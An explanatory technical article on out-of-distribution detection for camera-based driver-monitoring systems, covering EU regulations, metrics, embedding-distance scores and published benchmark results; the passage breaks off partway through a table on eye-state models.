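# Out-of-distribution detection for driver monitoring and its limits when the driver population changes

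## Driver monitoring, calibration populations and distribution shift

A driver-monitoring system estimates a driver's attention, drowsiness or activity, usually from a camera in the cabin, and warns the driver when the estimate indicates danger. Its makers train the model on images of a limited number of people in a limited number of cars. They then set the system's thresholds on data from a calibration population, which may be smaller than the training group. Once the car is on sale, anyone with a licence may drive it, including people unlike those in either group. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is one response to this problem. An OOD detector scores how much an input differs from the reference data, so that the system can withhold its estimate when the score is too high. However, the detector's threshold comes from the same limited data, so the detector can also fail on new drivers.

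### From image to warning

Driver monitors use cameras, vehicle signals such as steering and lane position, biological signals such as heart activity, or a mixture of these, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the British government's vehicle standards agency. The cameras generally use infrared light so that they can work in the dark. Software measures gaze direction, head position, blinking and eye closure from the images, then uses these measurements to estimate whether the driver is drowsy, distracted or unresponsive. The measurements give little indication that a driver is thinking about something else while looking at the road.

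Some systems apply rules to the measurements, while others use a neural network to classify the whole image as one of a list of activities. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) describes an image classifier. Each camera frame enters the network at 320 by 320 pixels. The network computes an embedding, a vector of features that represents the image, and uses it to calculate a probability for each of 17 behaviours, including normal driving, texting with the left hand, drinking, yawning and sleeping. The system raises an alert only when the probability of one behaviour stays at or above 0.75 for about a second, for instance for 20 consecutive frames at 20 frames a second. One frame below the threshold restarts the count. After an alert, a short cooldown stops the system from repeating it for the same event.

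The network spreads its probability over those 17 behaviours whatever the image shows. It has no class for a driver with a dog on her lap, so it gives her frames some other label, perhaps with high confidence. When no probability reaches 0.75, the system gives no alert, just as in safe driving, so the driver cannot tell the two cases apart.

None of the five stages in Ahsani and Khalaj's pipeline is an OOD detector. A detector would sit beside the classifier, take the frame or something the network has computed from it, and return a single number. If the number is above a threshold, the system abstains, meaning it withholds the prediction and passes the case to a fallback, such as a message that monitoring is unavailable. If the number is below the threshold, the prediction goes on to the alert logic. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system still gives a prediction.

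Detectors differ in what they take as input. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between confidence-based methods, which use the end of the network; feature-based methods, which use its internal representations; and external methods, which run a separate model. An embedding-distance gate, which rejects an input whose embedding lies too far from the reference embeddings, is feature-based.

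Some cars already make a cruder check of whether the camera can find a face at all. According to the manual that Deans and colleagues cite, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which lets the driver stop watching the road under certain conditions, will not engage if the camera cannot capture the driver's eyes or if dark glasses block infrared light. An OOD detector is for images that pass this check, where the face is clearly visible but unlike the faces in the reference data.

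### What EU law requires

New cars and vans in the EU must now have warnings for both driver distraction and drowsiness. The distraction rule is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), later numbered 2023/2590. Its final deadline passed this summer, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The older drowsiness rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), covers vehicles with a design speed above 70 km/h. Its two starting dates are given in the memorandum to the draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.4.2021* (2021).

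| | Distraction warning | Drowsiness warning |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicle types | from 7 July 2024 | from 6 July 2022 |
| All new vehicles | from 7 July 2026 | from 7 July 2024 |
| Warning due | after 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h or more; after 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more | at level 8 of the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake"); level 7 allowed |
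| Main signal | the driver's gaze | steering or lane position; no cabin camera needed |

"Looking down" means, roughly, a gaze more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye point, towards the lap, a phone or the gear lever. Either limit can be up to 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance.

A distraction system can be approved in the EU after being tested on very few people. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), the spot check needs one test driver. By default, that driver wears no glasses, hat or mask, has no facial hair except eyebrows, and sits with the eyes near the position that the car's designers assumed. Manufacturers may allow glasses or beards in the test. They must also document the number and demographics of their own test participants and show that the system works, within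 its declared limits, for a representative part of the EU's drivers, but the annexes set no minimum size for this wider group.

The drowsiness rule requires ten participants, which is a small sample of a driving population. If one driver in twenty steers in a way that defeats the system, a random sample of ten will include no such driver about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

When too little of a face is visible, the distraction rule requires the manufacturer to tell the driver about the limitation, though written information is enough. The annexes do not require a check on whether a clearly visible driver resembles the people in the manufacturer's tests. The European Commission does allow the system up to a minute of driving at 20 km/h or more to calibrate itself, and it forbids the system to identify the driver.

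### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. In the notation of Anthony and colleagues, the joint distribution p(x, y) of the input x and the correct label y differs between training and use.

In a covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the relation between input and correct label, stays the same. For example, moving the camera from the dashboard to the rear-view mirror changes how a texting driver looks in the image, but the correct label is still texting.

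A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, such as the driver with the dog. Anthony and colleagues describe it as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) roughly constant. This description fits their factory images, where a new kind of defect covers a small patch of an otherwise ordinary metal nut, better than it fits cabin images, where a new activity usually changes much of the picture.

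Population shift is a change in who the drivers are. For example, a carmaker might calibrate a system on its young test staff and then sell the car mostly to pensioners. Unlike the other two terms, this one names a cause, which can affect x and y in several ways. If the model works from whole pictures, new faces may cause only a covariate shift. If the system first reduces each picture to the height of the eye opening, p(y|x) may change as well, because a height that means half-shut eyes in one person is normal for another person who is awake. A new group may also differ only in how often each label occurs, as when night-shift workers take over a fleet and more of the driving is drowsy.

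When the drivers change, however, other conditions usually change too. A tall driver slides the seat back, which changes the distance and angle to the camera. An older group will probably include more people who wear glasses. Customers in another country may buy a different model with a different cabin, drive more in the dark, and have different driving habits. Deans and colleagues list skin colour, eye opening, glasses, facial hair, posture and distance from the sensor as factors that cause problems for camera systems. Some of these are lasting traits, while others vary from trip to trip. One fatigue monitor in their review, the RVS-350, comes with a statement that it does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows, which places them outside the product's intended population without any statistical test.

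Research data also combine changes of driver with changes of vehicle. Ahsani and Khalaj assembled about 800,000 labelled images from two licensed collections and their own recordings, and tested on drivers and vehicles absent from the training data. This is stricter than a subject-disjoint split, which only keeps the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets. However, if accuracy falls on the test images, the cause could be the new faces or the new cabins, and the split cannot show which.

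Separating the causes of a distribution shift requires controlling them in an experiment. *Cross-Camera Distracted Driver Classification Through Feature Disentanglement and Contrastive Learning* (Celona, Bianco and Napoletano, 2026) does this for the camera by training on every camera position in a dataset except one and testing on the one left out. A similar experiment for population shift would change only the people and keep the car, camera, lighting and tasks fixed. Without such control, a detector that flags a new group of drivers may be responding to a new camera.

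### How to measure a detector

A detector that gives higher scores to more unusual inputs flags those that score above a chosen threshold. (Anthony and colleagues score in the opposite direction, which doesn't affect what follows.) The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of shifted inputs that it accepts.

Both errors concern the input, not the driver's state. In the EU spot check, by contrast, a "false negative" is a distraction warning that the system should have given but did not. The most serious error about the driver is the unsafe false negative, in which the system accepts a prediction that the driver is in a safe state when the driver is not.

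Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The other common figure, FPR95, is the share of shifted inputs the detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is called a false positive rate because in-distribution inputs are conventionally labelled "positive", so an accepted shifted input counts as a false positive.

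A good AUROC can go with a poor miss rate. Suppose that in-distribution scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that shifted scores follow N(1.81,1). The difference between a random shifted score and a random in-distribution score then has mean 1.81 and standard deviation √2. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(1.81/√2) ≈ Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.90.

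Now choose the threshold that flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, which is 1.645. The detector misses every shifted input that scores below it:

miss rate = Φ(1.645 − 1.81) = Φ(−0.165) ≈ 0.43.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has an FPR95 of about 43%, meaning that it accepts 43% of shifted inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.165 reduces the misses to 5%, but the detector then flags 43% of ordinary inputs, which drivers would not tolerate. Holding both errors at 5% would require the two means to be 3.29 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC can be high despite large errors at usable thresholds because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would be useless in a car.

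The share of flags that are false also depends on how often shifted inputs occur. If they make up 100 frames in 10,000, the detector with 5% false alarms catches about 57 of them and wrongly flags 495 other frames, so roughly nine flags in ten are false. False alarms can also be spread unevenly across drivers, because frames of the same person resemble each other. A false-alarm rate of 5% could mean one flagged frame in twenty for every driver, or constant flags for one driver in twenty. In the second case, that driver has in effect no monitoring, despite belonging to the calibration population.

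### Three separate questions

When a carmaker starts selling an existing car in a new country, sales records or a survey of drivers can show whether the driver population has changed, without running the monitoring model. Checking whether accuracy has fallen requires recordings of the new drivers with trustworthy labels, such as where each person was looking or how sleepy they were, so that the error rate can be compared with that of the calibration population. The out-of-distribution detector responds to the change if it flags the new drivers' inputs more often than the old ones at the same threshold. If it flags 5% of both, it has not detected the change, whatever its AUROC on some other shift.

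An out-of-distribution detector's score measures how novel an input is, not whether the system's prediction is wrong. The driver population, the system's accuracy and the detector's flag rate can change in almost any combination. The system may stay accurate on new drivers while the detector flags them constantly, so it abstains for people it would have assessed accurately. It may become less accurate while the flag rate stays the same, so unsafe false negatives pass through as normal predictions. Accuracy can also fall with no change in the drivers, for instance when a camera works loose from its mounting.

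A detector may miss novelty that is obvious to a person. On photographs of skin lesions, Anthony and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score, a widely used distance in embedding space, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for detecting red ink marks than black ones, although black looks less like a reddish lesion. They worked with medical and factory images, so the figure does not carry over to vehicle cabins. But the finding is evidence against assuming that the more a driver's appearance differs from the calibration population, the more likely a detector is to flag that driver.

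The accuracy question is the hardest of the three to answer from outside a company. Deans and colleagues found no independent performance data for any of the aftermarket monitors they compared. The suppliers and fleet operators they interviewed said camera systems had improved greatly in two or three years, but that making them work for all drivers was still difficult.

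## How an embedding-distance gate works on road images

Building and running an embedding-distance gate takes five steps:

1. Choose an encoder, the neural network that turns an image into an embedding.
2. Run the reference images through the encoder and keep their embeddings, or a summary of them.
3. Fit a score that measures how far a new embedding lies from the reference embeddings.
4. Score a separate set of in-distribution images and read a threshold from the results.
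5. In use, embed and score each new frame, and abstain if the score is above the threshold.

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested embedding-distance gates on images of the road ahead. In several tests, the best gate caught nearly every unusual image, but results varied widely depending on which encoder and score were paired.

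### The encoder

The encoder that adds the least computation is the monitor's own network. It already computes an embedding for every frame in the layer just before the class scores, and the gate can reuse it. But the developer trained that network to distinguish a fixed list of activities, so the embedding may lack information that doesn't help with that task, including signs that a frame is unusual.

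A separate encoder avoids this dependence but requires running a second network. Keser and colleagues use vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad image collections for general use. They note that a separate encoder is also practical because the monitored network may be proprietary, with its inner layers closed to whoever builds the gate.

Each embedding in Keser and colleagues' main comparison has between 512 and 1,536 numbers. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning a person could name, such as "wears glasses", so the gate has to work from their statistics.

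### Mahalanobis distance

The standard distance score comes from Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Write φ(x) for the embedding of image x, and suppose that the reference images carry class labels, such as texting or drinking. The method first computes the mean embedding of each class c from its N_c images:

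μ_c = (1/N_c) × the sum of φ(x_i) over the images in class c.

It then pools the deviations from these means into one covariance matrix S, which all classes share. With N images in total, and c(i) for the class of image i,

S = (1/N) × the sum over all images of (φ(x_i) − μ_c(i)) (φ(x_i) − μ_c(i))ᵀ.

The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that shared spread:

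D²(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Suppose a single class in two dimensions has mean (0,0), variance 4 along the first axis, variance 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. S⁻¹ divides each squared coordinate by the variance along its axis, so the squared distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is a²/4 + b²/0.25.

- The point (3,0) has squared distance 9/4 = 2.25.
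- The point (0,1.5) has squared distance 2.25/0.25 = 9.

With a cut-off of 5.99, the gate accepts (3,0) and rejects (0,1.5), although (3,0) is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance. The reference data have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis, so (3,0) is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Along the second axis the standard deviation is 0.5, so (0,1.5) is three standard deviations away. The gate therefore allows larger deviations in directions where the reference images varied more.

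The cut-off of 5.99 comes from the two-dimensional normal distribution. If ordinary points follow that distribution, the share with a squared distance above t is exp(−t/2). Since exp(−5.99/2) is 0.05, the cut-off would flag 5% of them.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) splits this demanding condition into two assumptions, that the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution and that every class has the same covariance. The method also needs plenty of data. A covariance matrix for 1,024-dimensional embeddings has 524,800 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more than 1,024 reference images.

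A shared covariance matrix works poorly when the classes differ in spread. For example, if two equally common classes lie on a single axis, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 9, the shared variance is their average, 5. A point 3 units from the mean of the tight class is three of that class's standard deviations away, so its squared distance should be 9. With the shared variance it is only 9/5 = 1.8, and the gate accepts the point because 1.8 is below 3.84, the 5% cut-off for one dimension. The same cut-off flags about 14% of the wide class's own members and almost none of the tight class's. If the wide class were "reaching behind the seat", drivers who reached back would trigger more false alarms than the overall rate suggests.

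Müller and Hein found such mismatches in networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. If a class followed a normal distribution in a thousand dimensions, its embeddings would all have nearly the same length, close to the square root of ‖μ_c‖² plus the sum of the variances. In one network, SwinV2-B, the lengths varied much more than that, both within classes and between them. Length also correlated with the distance score, and images with short embeddings got small distances whether or not they belonged to a known category.

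This makes the gate fail on inputs that should be easy to detect. A plain black image activates a network weakly and so tends to get a short embedding, which the gate may accept. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with artificial images of this sort and counted a test as failed if the gate missed 10% or more of the images. The Mahalanobis gate failed 5 tests with one encoder, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a version of CLIP, a widely used foundation model. A hand over the cabin camera would produce a similar image, but the cruder check for a visible face should catch this.

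An encoder's classification accuracy did not predict whether the gate would perform poorly with it. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.5% for another network, a vision transformer. But on NINCO, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet categories, the Mahalanobis gate had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the less accurate network.

### Mahalanobis++

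Müller and Hein's repair is to divide every embedding by its length before doing anything else:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.

The class means, covariance matrix and distance then use φ̂ in place of φ. The assumptions are the same as before, but the scaled embeddings fit them better. In SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms also became more evenly spread across categories. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the wrongly flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 categories before scaling and 728 after.

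The scaled version passed all 17 artificial-image tests with each of the three encoders compared on them. Scaling also lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 encoders and five collections of unfamiliar photographs. FPR95 rose for only three encoders, two of which came from a training recipe that already produced embeddings of well-behaved length. An older fix, which subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the classes together, averaged 41.8%.

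A gate that misses 35% of unfamiliar images is still leaky. The lowest average that Müller and Hein report for any encoder is 17.7%.

Scaling discards information. The embeddings (1,1) and (10,10) become identical, so the gate can't detect a shift that changes only the length of the vectors. A developer can check in advance whether an encoder needs scaling, without any unusual images, by comparing the lengths of the reference embeddings with those a normal distribution would produce.

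### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the normal distribution. They scale each reference embedding to length 1, giving vectors z_1 to z_n, and store all of them. The score of a new image with scaled embedding z is

r_k(x) = the k-th smallest of the distances ‖z − z_1‖, …, ‖z − z_n‖.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the nearest embeddings by distance are also the nearest by angle. Suppose three reference embeddings point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and a new one points at 40. Its distances to them are 0.68, 0.52 and 0.35, so the score is 0.35 with k = 1 and 0.68 with k = 3.

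The value of k sets how many similar reference frames a new image needs for the gate to accept it. With k = 1, a single odd frame in the reference set, such as one where a sleeve covered half the lens, makes the gate accept every similar frame later. With k = 50, it needs fifty similar frames. This disadvantages drivers who are rare in the reference set. If a driver contributed only 30 frames, the fiftieth neighbour of any new frame of her must show somebody else. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a set of 50,000 small images and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

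Scaling is essential here too. On ImageNet, leaving it out raised the FPR95 of Sun and colleagues' method by 61 percentage points. In their network, ordinary images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so without scaling they ended up far from one another. Müller and Hein found that this pattern doesn't hold for networks in general, which is another reason to look at the encoder before choosing a score.

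Sun and colleagues describe the method as free of distributional assumptions, which is true for the reference data. The distance estimates density, since the reference data are dense wherever the k nearest neighbours lie within a small radius. However, their proof that the rule matches the best possible detector assumes that unusual images are equally likely to land anywhere outside the dense region. They assume this because the real distribution is unknown. Embeddings of new drivers in the same seat and in front of the same camera are unlikely to scatter like that, and will probably land near or among the reference embeddings.

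Storing the embeddings for all of ImageNet takes about 8 gigabytes, since it has about a thousand images in each of its thousand categories and each embedding consists of 2,048 four-byte numbers. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the images, which takes about 80 megabytes, worked about as well. With an ordinarily trained encoder, FPR95 was 54.3% with the 1% sample and 54.7% with the full set.

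They report that, surprisingly, the full nearest-neighbour search was faster than Mahalanobis distance, taking 10.3 milliseconds per image against 35.8. The simplest method, which only reads the network's output, took 7.0. The number of classes probably explains much of the gap between the first two. Calculating Mahalanobis distance directly means multiplying by the 2,048-by-2,048 matrix once for each of 1,000 classes, which is about 4 billion multiplications, while comparing the image with a million stored vectors takes about 2 billion. A driver monitor with 17 classes would need only 17 of these matrix multiplications per image, so Mahalanobis distance might be the faster method there.

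The two studies disagree about which score is better. With a standard ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour gate had an average FPR95 of 55%, against 87% for the Mahalanobis gate. Across 44 encoders and a partly different choice of test images, Müller and Hein found 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 42.5% for plain Mahalanobis and 34.9% for the scaled version. One of their encoders, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method that pulls the embeddings of same-class images together, helps to explain the gap. With it, FPR95 was 95.5% for plain Mahalanobis, 47.0% for nearest neighbours and 44.5% for scaled Mahalanobis. In that case, most of the nearest-neighbour method's advantage over plain Mahalanobis came from its built-in scaling. No ranking of the scores holds for all encoders, so a carmaker would have to repeat the comparison with its own.

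### Cosine similarity

The simplest scores use only direction. Keser and colleagues try two. Average pairwise similarity is the mean cosine between the new embedding f and every reference embedding f_i:

APS(x) = (1/n) × the sum of cos(f, f_i) over all n reference images.

Mean feature similarity compares f with the average reference embedding f̄ instead:

MFS(x) = cos(f, f̄).

A high average cosine means that an image is ordinary, so the gate flags images with low averages. Keser and colleagues regard the pairwise version as too slow for use in a car, because it compares each frame with every reference image. A developer can avoid those comparisons by scaling the reference embeddings to length 1, averaging them once, and storing the resulting vector. Because the cosine is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, the dot product of the scaled new embedding with the stored vector exactly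 equals the average of the cosines.

Both versions assume that ordinary images cluster around one direction, and neither accounts for spread. Suppose a cabin camera's daytime frames all have the embedding (1,0) and its night-time frames (0,1), in equal numbers. Their average points halfway between the two. A new frame with embedding (1,1) gets a mean feature similarity of 1, the highest possible, although no reference frame resembles it. The real day and night frames get only 0.71. A nearest-neighbour gate would flag the new frame, and so would a Mahalanobis gate that treated day and night as separate classes.

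The table compares the resource requirements for a hypothetical cabin monitor with 17 classes, 100,000 reference frames and embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers. It excludes the encoder, which accounts for most of the computation in every case.

| Score | What it assumes | Memory | Multiplications per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | each class has a normal distribution; all share one covariance | about 4 MB | about 1.1 million, with the means transformed in advance |
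| Mahalanobis++ | the same, after scaling to length 1 | about 4 MB | about 1.1 million |
| k nearest neighbours | unusual frames lie far from the stored ones | about 410 MB | about 100 million for a full search |
| Cosine to the mean | ordinary frames cluster around one direction | about 4 KB | one or two thousand |

### Reading the threshold

Because real embeddings don't follow a normal distribution exactly, a cut-off such as 5.99 can give a false-alarm rate far from 5%. Researchers usually set the threshold from the scores of in-distribution images instead, as both Sun and colleagues and Müller and Hein do.

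Suppose a developer scores 1,000 calibration frames and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the 951st smallest score, and the gate flags any frame that scores higher. The score of a new frame of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of 1,001 places in the ranking, and 50 of those are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 50/1,001, or just under 5%. If the threshold were the 950th smallest score, the chance would be 51/1,001, or just over 5%.

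The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With a single set of 1,000 independent frames, the long-run rate will usually lie between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The calibration frames must be different from the ones used to fit the score. In a nearest-neighbour gate, every reference frame is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so a threshold set on reference frames would be too low and the gate would flag too many new frames. The calculation also treats frames as independent draws. At 20 frames a second, 1,000 frames could be 50 seconds of one person, so calibrating by driver gives a different and more realistic result than calibrating by frame.

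The procedure sets the false-alarm rate for frames like the calibration frames. It doesn't measure the miss rate, because it uses no shifted images.

### What Keser and colleagues tested

Keser and colleagues presented their study at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025. Their reference set was the training part of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities across Germany. The validation part of Cityscapes supplied the ordinary test images. They then added images with three sorts of change:

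- **New objects.** Lost and Found has photographs of German streets with cargo, cones and other small hazards on the road. Bravo-Synobj consists of Cityscapes images into which a generative model has painted objects. Both are semantic shifts.
- **New conditions.** Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog at several strengths, and two other sets add artificial rain and lens flare. A further collection, ACDC, has real photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For ACDC the reference images were its own clear-weather photographs. All of these are covariate shifts.
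- **Both at once.** The Indian Driving Dataset comes from Indian roads, and SegmentMeIfYouCan has unusual obstacles along with different surroundings.

The 19 encoders tested came from four families. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. DINO and its successor, DINOv2, learned from unlabeled images. Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in text.

Each encoder was paired with five scores. Two were the cosine scores above, and a third came from a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the reference embeddings. The other two estimate the density of the reference embeddings. One of these uses a Gaussian mixture, which models the embeddings as several overlapping normal distributions, each with its own mean and covariance, and needs no class labels. With only one component, it ranks images exactly as Mahalanobis distance to a single mean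 would.

The last score used a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation g from the reference embeddings to a standard normal distribution. Each layer leaves half of the numbers alone and uses them to decide how to stretch and shift the other half, which keeps the transformation easy to reverse. The estimated density at an embedding f is

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J(f)|,

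where N is the standard normal density and the determinant of the Jacobian J measures how much g stretches the space around f. A low density marks the image as unusual. Unlike a single covariance matrix, a flow can follow a curved or lopsided cloud of points.

### What the gates caught

The best combination was the larger Grounding DINO encoder with a normalising flow. The table gives its FPR95 in four tests, next to three alternatives. The first also uses a flow and the same type of encoder, but the encoder was trained only on ImageNet. The other two run on a network built to label the parts of Cityscapes street scenes. They are nearest neighbours and GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the network's gradients.

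| Test images | Grounding DINO with flow | ImageNet encoder with flow | GradNorm | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (real objects) | 16% | 44% | 43% | 78% |
| Bravo-Synobj (painted objects) | 2% | 53% | 94% | 91% |
| Thick artificial fog | 0% | 35% | 6% | 88% |
| Artificial rain | at most 2% | 5% | 0% | 94% |

This is strong evidence that a distance or density gate can work on vehicle images. The gate needed neither labels nor access to the network it was protecting. It caught both small objects and bad weather, which GradNorm did not. On the Indian images, its miss rate rounded to 0%, and CLIP's encoders did equally well.

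The encoder matters at least as much as the score. Keser and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild an image, on Cityscapes itself. When these were the encoders, every score missed at least 56% of Lost and Found. The encoder also partly explains the poor nearest-neighbour result in the table, because that gate ran on features of the street-labelling network. The comparison doesn't include a nearest-neighbour score on foundation-model embeddings, so it cannot show that flows are better than nearest neighbours when both have a good encoder.

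Broad training helped more with objects than with weather. One CLIP encoder uses the ResNet-50 architecture, so it can be compared directly with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When both used a Gaussian mixture, the CLIP encoder missed fewer images with new objects (36% against 62% on Lost and Found, 66% against 75% on painted objects) but more images with thick fog (47% against 28%) and artificial rain (43% against 23%).

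Performance also fell as the shifts became milder. With thin fog in place of thick, the miss rate of the best gate rose from 0% to 36%. The same gate caught artificial rain almost perfectly, because those images show drops on the lens. It missed 35% of ACDC's real rain photographs, which mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. DINOv2 did much worse than Grounding DINO on fog. Its largest encoder with a flow missed 54% of the thick fog and 83% of the thin. An encoder that produces nearly the same embedding with and without fog may be very good for recognising cars in fog, but its embeddings give a gate little basis for detecting the fog.

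Some of the gate's successes are hard to explain. The Indian images differ from Cityscapes in roads, vehicles, weather and recording set-up, so a perfect score does not show which of these the gate responded to. Lost and Found is closer to Cityscapes but was still recorded separately, so a useful control would be images of the same streets without the lost cargo. If the gate flagged those too, it would be reacting to the recording rather than the objects. The objects painted into Cityscapes scenes avoid this problem, but the painting may leave traces that a real object would not.

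Speed is a smaller problem. On a server-grade graphics card, with images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed 16 frames a second and CLIP's ResNet-50 processed 64. Ahsani and Khalaj's low-cost driver monitor uses images with about a twentieth as many pixels, but it runs on much weaker hardware. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every n-th frame or shrinking the images. A gate that looks for a new kind of driver would probably need to check only once a second, because the driver rarely changes during a trip.

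### Do the flagged images cause more errors?

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the score was related to mistakes. They ran three street-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images, ranked those images by their estimated density under the best gate, and kept only the 75%, 50% or 25% with the highest density. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area and averages over classes.

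For the network based on ResNet-50, this figure rose from 43.6% on all images to 44.7%, 46.9% and 49.4% as the filter became stricter. The other two networks improved by about 4 to 5 points at the strictest setting. So the networks did worse, on average, on the images that looked less familiar.

The system rejected three in four images for an improvement of less than 6 points. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the gate rejected practically every Indian image, so a car using it would have had almost no accepted output on Indian roads. The filtering experiment worked only because it ignored this threshold and ranked the Indian images against each other. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that removing the rejected images from the average amounts to assuming a perfectly reliable fallback. In a driver monitor, the fallback might be a dashboard message that the driver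 ignores.

### Using unusual images to set the threshold

Keser and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, which is true of steps 1 to 3 of the gate, but they set the threshold with "few ID and OOD samples", meaning examples of ordinary and unusual images. Sun and colleagues set theirs with ordinary images only. Lee and colleagues had already used both kinds in the original Mahalanobis method. They computed a distance at several layers of the network and combined the distances with a logistic regression, which has to be fitted to examples of both.

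The published AUROC and FPR95 figures do not depend on this step. It becomes difficult when the gate is installed in a car, because the gate needs one fixed cut-off and the examples available for setting it may not resemble later images.

Choosing a threshold using samples of thick fog can make the gate miss more thin fog. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for ordinary images, 1.5 for thin fog and 6 for thick fog. A developer with samples of thick fog could reasonably set the threshold at 3, halfway between the means for ordinary images and thick fog. The gate would then flag 0.1% of ordinary images and miss 0.1% of the thick fog, but it would miss 93% of the thin fog. If the developer had used only ordinary images and accepted 5% false alarms, the threshold would have been 1.645, and the gate would still have missed 56% of the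 thin fog.

The choice of encoder and score also depends on unusual examples, because test results on shifted images determine which of the 95 combinations (19 encoders and five scores) is best. With the larger Grounding DINO encoder, the miss rate on Lost and Found ranged from 16% with the flow to 54% with the support vector machine. With CLIP's largest ResNet, the flow was the worst of the five scores on the same images, at 37%, and the Gaussian mixture was the best, at 23%. A developer without shifted images would have no obvious way to know which score works best with a given encoder, and could easily pick a combination that does far worse than the headline figure.

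A carmaker can prepare for a shift it foresees. For example, it can photograph people in sunglasses, cover half the lens, or move the camera, then use the images to choose the encoder and estimate a miss rate for each case. It has no such images for an unforeseen shift. If the driver population changes, the carmaker needs recordings of the new drivers. Once labelled, those recordings would also let it check the monitor's accuracy directly.

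## Eye-state and distraction models on new people and cameras

Researchers can use public image collections to check a model's accuracy on new people, by training it on one group and testing it on labelled images of another. The studies below use this method to measure the loss of accuracy in two driver-monitoring tasks, telling open eyes from closed ones and classifying activities such as texting. None of them tests whether an OOD detector would have flagged the new images, a question that a later section takes up.

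### Six eye-state models on a second collection

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, trained six small neural networks to detect whether an eye is open, which camera-based drowsiness monitors rely on. The images came from MRL Eye, a collection of about 85,000 near-infrared pictures of single eyes from 37 people. Florez-Zela used images of 26 people for training, another six for deciding when to stop training, and the remaining five for testing.

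He then ran the same networks, without further training, on 107,350 frames of 14 people from RT-BENE, a dataset for detecting blinks in natural surroundings. For each frame, he averaged each network's open-eye probabilities for the left and right eyes, and counted the eyes as open if the average was at least 0.5.

His main measure is Macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight however rare one of them is. For each class, precision P is the share of frames given that label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of that class's frames that get the label. Then

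F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and Macro-F1 = (F1 for open + F1 for closed or blink) / 2.

| Network | Macro-F1, MRL Eye | Macro-F1, RT-BENE | Open eyes classified as closed, MRL Eye | Open frames classified as blinks, RT-BENE | Blinks classified as open, RT-BENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.979 | 0.603 | 4% | 18% | 6% |
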